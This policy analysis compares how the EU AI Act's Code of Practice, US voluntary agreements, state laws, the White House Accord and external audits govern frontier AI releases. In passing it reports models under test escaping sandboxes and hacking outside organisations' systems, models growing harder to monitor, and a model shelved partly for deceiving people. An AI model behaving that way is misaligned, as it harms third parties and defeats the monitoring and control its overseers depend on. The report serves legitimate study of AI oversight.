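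Companies also have to use independent external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm, any gains over the reference model on relevant benchmarks must be insignificant, and there must be no other sign that the risk has grown. A small, cheap version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship model normally couldn't. One gap is that a model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can be the reference, even though it never went through the Code's assessment.

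The second exception is for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it also means that a shortage reduces outside checking without stopping any releases.

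After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### What signing gives a company

A provider that signs the Code may "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than a "presumption of conformity", which some commentators wrongly say signing gives. *Article 55* attaches that presumption only to harmonised standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission can accept that a provider followed the Code and still find that it did too little.

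*Article 56*, which governs codes of practice, doesn't change this. It originally included a paragraph, reproduced in Springlex (2024), that let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The July 2026 amendments replaced that paragraph with one that requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the Act's obligations and to publish its view of the code's adequacy, but doesn't mention approval. *Article 55* still refers to "an approved code of practice", which seems to be a leftover from the original wording. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

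The benefits of signing are mostly practical. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promises signatories a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and says it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It also gave them a year's leniency, until August 2, 2026, by treating those that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

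A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to show that it meets the same duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. They also warn that the company may receive more requests for information than signatories.

The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. If a signatory skips an external evaluation, the Commission can't fine it for breaking the Code. It would have to show that the company failed to evaluate the model or mitigate its risks as Article 55 requires. Breaking the commitment would be useful evidence of that, particularly if the company couldn't point to another method of complying.

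A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would give providers more certainty, because following it would earn them a presumption of conformity that the Code can't give. No such standard existed in August 2026, and the Code was still the main route to compliance. The July amendments tell the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

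### Who has signed

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Microsoft and IBM also signed in 2025. Many small companies have signed too, but the Safety and Security chapter usually doesn't affect them because they have no model with systemic risk.

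xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules in those areas. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any of the Code. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August.

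These gaps matter because Meta and the Chinese developers have released some of the most widely used open-weight models, which are the hardest to safeguard robustly. These developers must still comply with the Act if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but the AI Office has no agreed process for monitoring their compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with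 a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its enforcement powers, which include fines, when these discussions aren't enough.

The AI Office used them within weeks. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't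 name the companies.

After the incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, the AI Office had by October sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a report by the broadcaster Euronews.

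In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission had not yet fined anyone under these rules.

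### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Any case about the incidents may depend on whether the Act applies to a model in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and lawyers disagree about the answer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Act can be read either way on whether its duties apply before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model that breaks out of a test is not legally a general-purpose AI model. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, and this would mean very little if the duty began only at release.

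The answer could also differ between models. Testing a model that is already on sale doesn't take it outside the definition. In its answers on the guidelines, the European Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process essential to a service the company provides to others. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to help run its main product might therefore come under the rules.

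The Code is much clearer. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development and to take security measures, including sandboxes that reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Code only helps companies follow the law and can't extend it. If a court accepted the literal reading, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no legal duty to do what they promised here.

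### Too much trust, or too many rules?

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan's report on the start of enforcement put the team at 36. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also asked for faster hiring and higher pay for technical experts, as at AISI. The July 2026 amendments provide for "adequate resources" for the office, but they set no number and make the resources subject to the normal budget procedure. They also give the office more to do, including sole supervision of many AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model.

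A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had recommended, and another for businesses that build on a provider's model.

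Critics argue that the system still depends too much on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The company reports how much computing power it uses, chooses its risk tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report explaining why the result is acceptable. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, and to fine providers and remove models from the market where necessary.

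The Code partly addresses this by requiring Model Reports to include outside evaluators' reports where available, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. But if 5% of a model's outputs in a test showed a problem, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five samples did (0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples or run its own tests, but both require staff. Some claims, such as how closely a company monitors its own unreleased models, are hard to check from outside with any number of staff. For these, the whistleblower channel may be more useful than another evaluation.

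Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the release of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

The complaint about delay is weak for the Model Report, because a company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to read the report. On trade secrets, the Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, and companies can remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish. In reply to Kaplan's main point, the Commission says the Code only helps companies meet duties they already have. This is legally true, but signatories also take on specific commitments that aren't in *Article 55*, such as using external evaluators and having a senior manager for risk who isn't also in charge of research or products.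 A company that objects to these commitments can propose its own method, but must then defend it.

Kaplan's point about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art", whose meaning will change as methods improve. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But in October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a whole report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on how to interpret one of the Code's ten commitments, which deals with who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

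## What does the United States rely on instead of a general federal law?

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to assess an AI model before release or to run filters on it. Companies instead make promises to the White House, give government testers access by agreement, and follow official guidance if they choose to. Some older federal powers, such as export controls and consumer protection, can affect a release, and a few states have passed their own laws.

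### Promises and testing agreements since 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. The tests would cover risks such as a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available, and the companies meant it to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

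Biden added a legal duty that October through an executive order. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to inform the government and share the results of their red-teaming. The order didn't let officials block a release. A later president could also revoke it without Congress, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes the policy that followed as focused on deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control.

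The testing agreements continued after the change of president. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), officials said the new partnerships built on the Biden-era agreements, which they had renegotiated.

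These agreements give the government information about a model but no veto over its release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could shape how and when models come out. A company that learns of a serious flaw from government testers may well want to fix it before release, if only because the testers would know about the flaw too.

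### What the official guidance recommends

CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. Its AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023 and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Barrett and colleagues explain that these cover setting a company's policies and responsibilities, identifying risks, measuring them, and deciding what to do about them.

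NIST's voluntary framework recommends that a company safely stop developing and deploying a system that poses an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, until the risk is under control. But the company decides what is unacceptable. NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI, including a bank's loan-scoring tool, so it doesn't specify which tests a frontier model should pass.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 is more specific. Predeployment testing is one of its four main topics, and it warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. It also recommends content filters, which can use fixed rules or trained models to flag problematic inputs and outputs. It sets no target for how much harmful content a filter should catch or how many harmless requests it may block.

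A separate NIST draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comes closer to the safety cases that developers now write. It advises developers to estimate how people could misuse a model, decide how much misuse risk to accept, and make sure they have managed that risk before release. NIST published a second draft in January 2025 but had not finalized it when the administration changed.

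In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the new US administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. Those deletions wouldn't affect the advice on testing. The administration also assigned NIST's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, a narrower task than assessing all their risks.

### The secret testing framework

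By the spring of 2026, the White House wanted a more formal way to examine models that could hack. On May 21, Trump refused to sign an early version of an executive order for this purpose, after telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of the US lead over China. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that the version he signed on June 2 gave the government less time to review a model than some in the industry had expected.

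The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks officials to design a voluntary procedure under which a developer can ask the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities, after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Selected "trusted partners" then get the model before everyone else, so that those who run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

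Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations and twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The procedure also wouldn't have been designed to catch the faults, reportedly including deceiving people, that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

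The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. It had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4, and the companies agreed to it.

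*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on people familiar with the talks and other reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Companies should submit models nearly ready for launch rather than early versions. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the company's staff may have limited access. These restrictions could reduce the risks of using an unreleased model inside the company, which many other rules overlook.

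Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. That is a strange omission if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities before release, since nobody can recall these models afterwards. Developers of open-weight models worry that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out except the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

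There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might use the results to choose models. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers or how the government picks trusted partners. Early access to the best model is valuable, and without published criteria the public can't tell whether a hospital got it because it needed protection or because it had political connections.

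The order also has the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, since they already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

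### How the government can stop a release anyway

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. The controls came from a different legal power, so they do not contradict the order, but a company deciding whether to volunteer its model for review has to consider both.

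This may be why lawyers hesitate to call the arrangement simply voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the substantial machinery behind it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warns developers that participation may become an industry norm. For example, a large customer could start to expect it, or a company might fear harsher treatment from officials if it declined.

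Export controls are also a crude way to deal with a weak filter. The June controls targeted foreign nationals but ended up cutting off every user. A law on AI models could specify what evidence the government needs before it acts, how long a suspension lasts and how a company can appeal.

### The White House Accord

The summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into real organisations' systems, led to a broader promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models and host other companies' models, did not sign.

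According to Mascellino, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
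- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Banks and other large companies organise their finances in much the same way. This works fairly well there because auditors have detailed accounting standards to check against, and the law requires public companies to have audits. Frontier AI has no settled standard for adequate control, and no federal law requires an audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies will help write the rules for their own auditors.

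The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (The White House statement lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
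| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board. The statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but what the auditor then examines matters much more.

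None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls and the board committee should make sure problems get fixed, but a company could release a model while that work continues. A board can overrule its managers, but it already had that power before the accord.

Filters don't appear in Mascellino's account of the four layers either. A company might count them among its internal controls, but it could also satisfy the first layer with a monitor that records dangerous exchanges without blocking them. The accord therefore gives little guidance on how strong a filter should be before a dangerous model goes on general release. It mainly concerns whether a company monitors its models and whether someone checks that it does.

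The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, may eventually fill some of these gaps. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told companies to report incidents. Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

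Such a body could be much stronger than the accord. US stockbrokers have one called FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. It works because federal law requires most brokers to belong and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it. An AI version that companies could leave freely would have little power over the company most tempted to break the rules.

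### CAISSI's independence

CAISSI has more direct experience of testing these companies' models than any other part of government, but it is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also lost two directors since April 2026. The first lasted only days and the second resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has also been its acting director since then.

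The centre is nominally part of the Commerce Department, but in October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials work from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

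Critics fear that officials could soften or hold back findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Both could happen. A tester can be useful without being independent of the government, but its findings should not depend on whether they are convenient for the people it reports to.

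The larger problem is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments. Congress began asking why in August. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it said that the centre's researchers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISSI doesn't publish, outsiders learn its opinion only from the company it tested, which has little reason to quote an unfavourable one. With cars, the government publishes crash test results, so buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

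### State laws that make companies follow their own policies

California and New York have given voluntary frameworks legal force without writing the safety rules themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

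A developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards, so NIST's voluntary guidance has some influence here.

If a company's framework promises output filters on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company releases such a model without them, California's attorney general can now seek a penalty in court under SB 53. Before that law, the company would have faced some bad publicity for breaking its own policy. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report certain dangers.

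New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, now follows much the same plan. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
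| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires filters or sets a maximum risk. A company can also rewrite its framework, although in California it has to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If precise promises carry more legal risk, lawyers will advise companies to make vague ones. For example, a company could break a promise to withhold any model for which its red team finds a universal jailbreak, but it could hardly break a promise to use "appropriate safeguards."

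Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could undo this approach. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The president can't override state laws by executive order alone. However, an earlier Trump order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department has joined xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado law is a different kind of law from SB 53, but the case shows that the administration is willing to take states to court over AI.

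### When a safety claim becomes a consumer matter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company doesn't have to publish a safety policy to do business, but anything it tells customers about its safeguards must be true.

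The FTC's power to act against deception also works best on precise claims. When Anthropic says that a new classifier blocks a particular attack in over 99% of cases, someone with access to the classifier can check. It would be much harder to prove that a company deceived anyone by calling its safeguards robust. A company that openly described its filters as weak might avoid a deception charge however large the risk, because the charge depends on whether the claim was honest. The FTC could still argue that the release was unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

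In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Unlike the accord, these demands are legally binding, but they don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

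The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The same official is therefore helping to negotiate voluntary deadlines with companies while the FTC investigates two of them. This may make the companies take the deadlines more seriously. It could also tempt the government to go easy on a company that cooperates, or to use an investigation to get promises that no law requires.

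### The arguments over self-regulation

Speed is a good reason to let companies regulate themselves. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The six US companies signed their accord in September and are supposed to have auditors by the end of December. Models now get perfect scores on tests that separated strong ones from weak ones a year ago, so a law that named those tests would already be out of date. The companies also know far more about their models than a centre with $10 million a year can find out.

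Even without a law, companies have reasons to be cautious, since a model that hacks strangers or ignores its instructions is bad for business. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no US law required it to. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said after the signing of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Trump described it as morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

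The main argument against self-policing is that a company bears only part of the harm it may cause. In a hypothetical case, fixing a weak filter would delay a release by a month and cost the company $200 million, including $150 million in business lost to rivals. Releasing the model now would cause $1 billion in expected harm, but the company expects to bear only $100 million of that through lawsuits and lost trust. Releasing it now would therefore save the company $100 million, even though society would lose far more. California's maximum penalty for one violation would reduce that saving by 1%.

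If a law held every rival to the same standard, they would have to wait too. The company would no longer lose business to them, so the delay would cost it only $50 million and it would be better off fixing the filter. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow on its own. A voluntary accord could have the same effect, but only if the signatories trusted each other and no serious competitor stayed outside. Trump's concern about China is an objection here because a US law wouldn't make Chinese developers wait. The objection is weaker where customers wouldn't use a Chinese model anyway.

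There is also some evidence that executives don't always heed internal warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord calls for would help only if managers had to act on what it told them.

People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have both objected to the secrecy of the present arrangements. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, as saying that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, fears a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. If a voluntary framework is secret, a company that loses out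 under it has no published rule to cite, and neither does a citizen who thinks the government let a dangerous model through.

Representative Lori Trahan and the other sponsors of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act want a civilian-led federal framework for oversight that Congress and the public could question. Congress could require companies to assess their models, publish their reasons and submit to outside checks, while leaving the methods to a body that can update them. It would still have to decide how much risk is too much and who can block a deployment, which the accord leaves to each company.

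## Who checks that companies keep to voluntary standards, and do they?

The companies that signed the White House Accord are supposed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The audit could range from two weeks of testing one model to months of reading internal records, and a company can do well on one kind of check while failing another.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Suppose a company says its output filter scans every exchange on its service and stops 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Outsiders could check this claim in three ways.

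Outside checkers could test the product, but they need access to the model, preferably in several versions, with and without its filters. They could prove that a particular jailbreak works, or report that they found none in the time they had. They wouldn't know from testing whether the filter also runs for customers who reach the model by another route, or whether the company will loosen it later.

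Outside reviewers could check the company's own risk assessment. They would need the document, ideally without redactions, and enough expertise to notice a weak step, such as a 95% figure that counts single prompts rather than whole attempts. They can establish that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but they have to trust that the evidence itself is accurate.

A third option is to audit the company's practices, comparing what it says with its settings, logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Only an audit can establish that the filter was on for every customer all year, but it requires far more access than the other two options.

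Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained an example of what the first two checks can miss. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Someone who attacked the filters for two weeks could easily miss such a gap, and someone who reviewed an earlier report couldn't have found it there, because the company didn't yet know about it. An auditor who regularly compared the filters' logs with the company's traffic would have had a better chance of finding it.

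METR has done both kinds of work at Anthropic. It spent ten days testing Claude Opus 5.5. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so readers can't treat the test as a check on the company's promises.

A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the veto makes a series of such reviews hard to interpret, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

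### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor also evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit should give.

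| Level | What the auditor relies on | Where it stood in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements; risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
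| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level is so demanding because an auditor who wanted to rule out a secret model would have to account for nearly all of a company's hardware and know that the company's list of chips was complete. For example, suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and an auditor can account for the use of 98% of them. If each of the other 2,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, they could reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about five months.

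Reaching AAL-3 and AAL-4 therefore depends partly on new technology. Auditors need ways to examine information that is too sensitive to leave the company, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for them. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring between audits, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend that the leading companies start piloting the higher levels now, before anyone needs to rely on them.

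There are too few qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Governments could create demand by requiring audits of the AI they buy.

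Many of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies or promote auditing, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they acknowledge that a bad auditing system could become a checkbox exercise. This could most obviously happen if a company chose and paid its auditor, who would then want to be hired again. METR avoids that financial incentive by taking no payment, but it still depends on companies for access.

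### METR inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an audit that METR has published about Anthropic is its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

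Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the work, says METR got more access than it expected. It also says METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied on records, which were the better evidence, and on what people told it. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

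During this work, METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report, using both the public version and a private one. In the public version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of the doubling that its policy sets as a threshold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

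Nobody can measure this quantity well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores since October 2025, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, but it gave readers of the public version the impression that the company was safely below its threshold.

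METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disputed Anthropic's statement about the early warning threshold, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but METR's assessment became public on November 5, almost 12 weeks after Anthropic's report.

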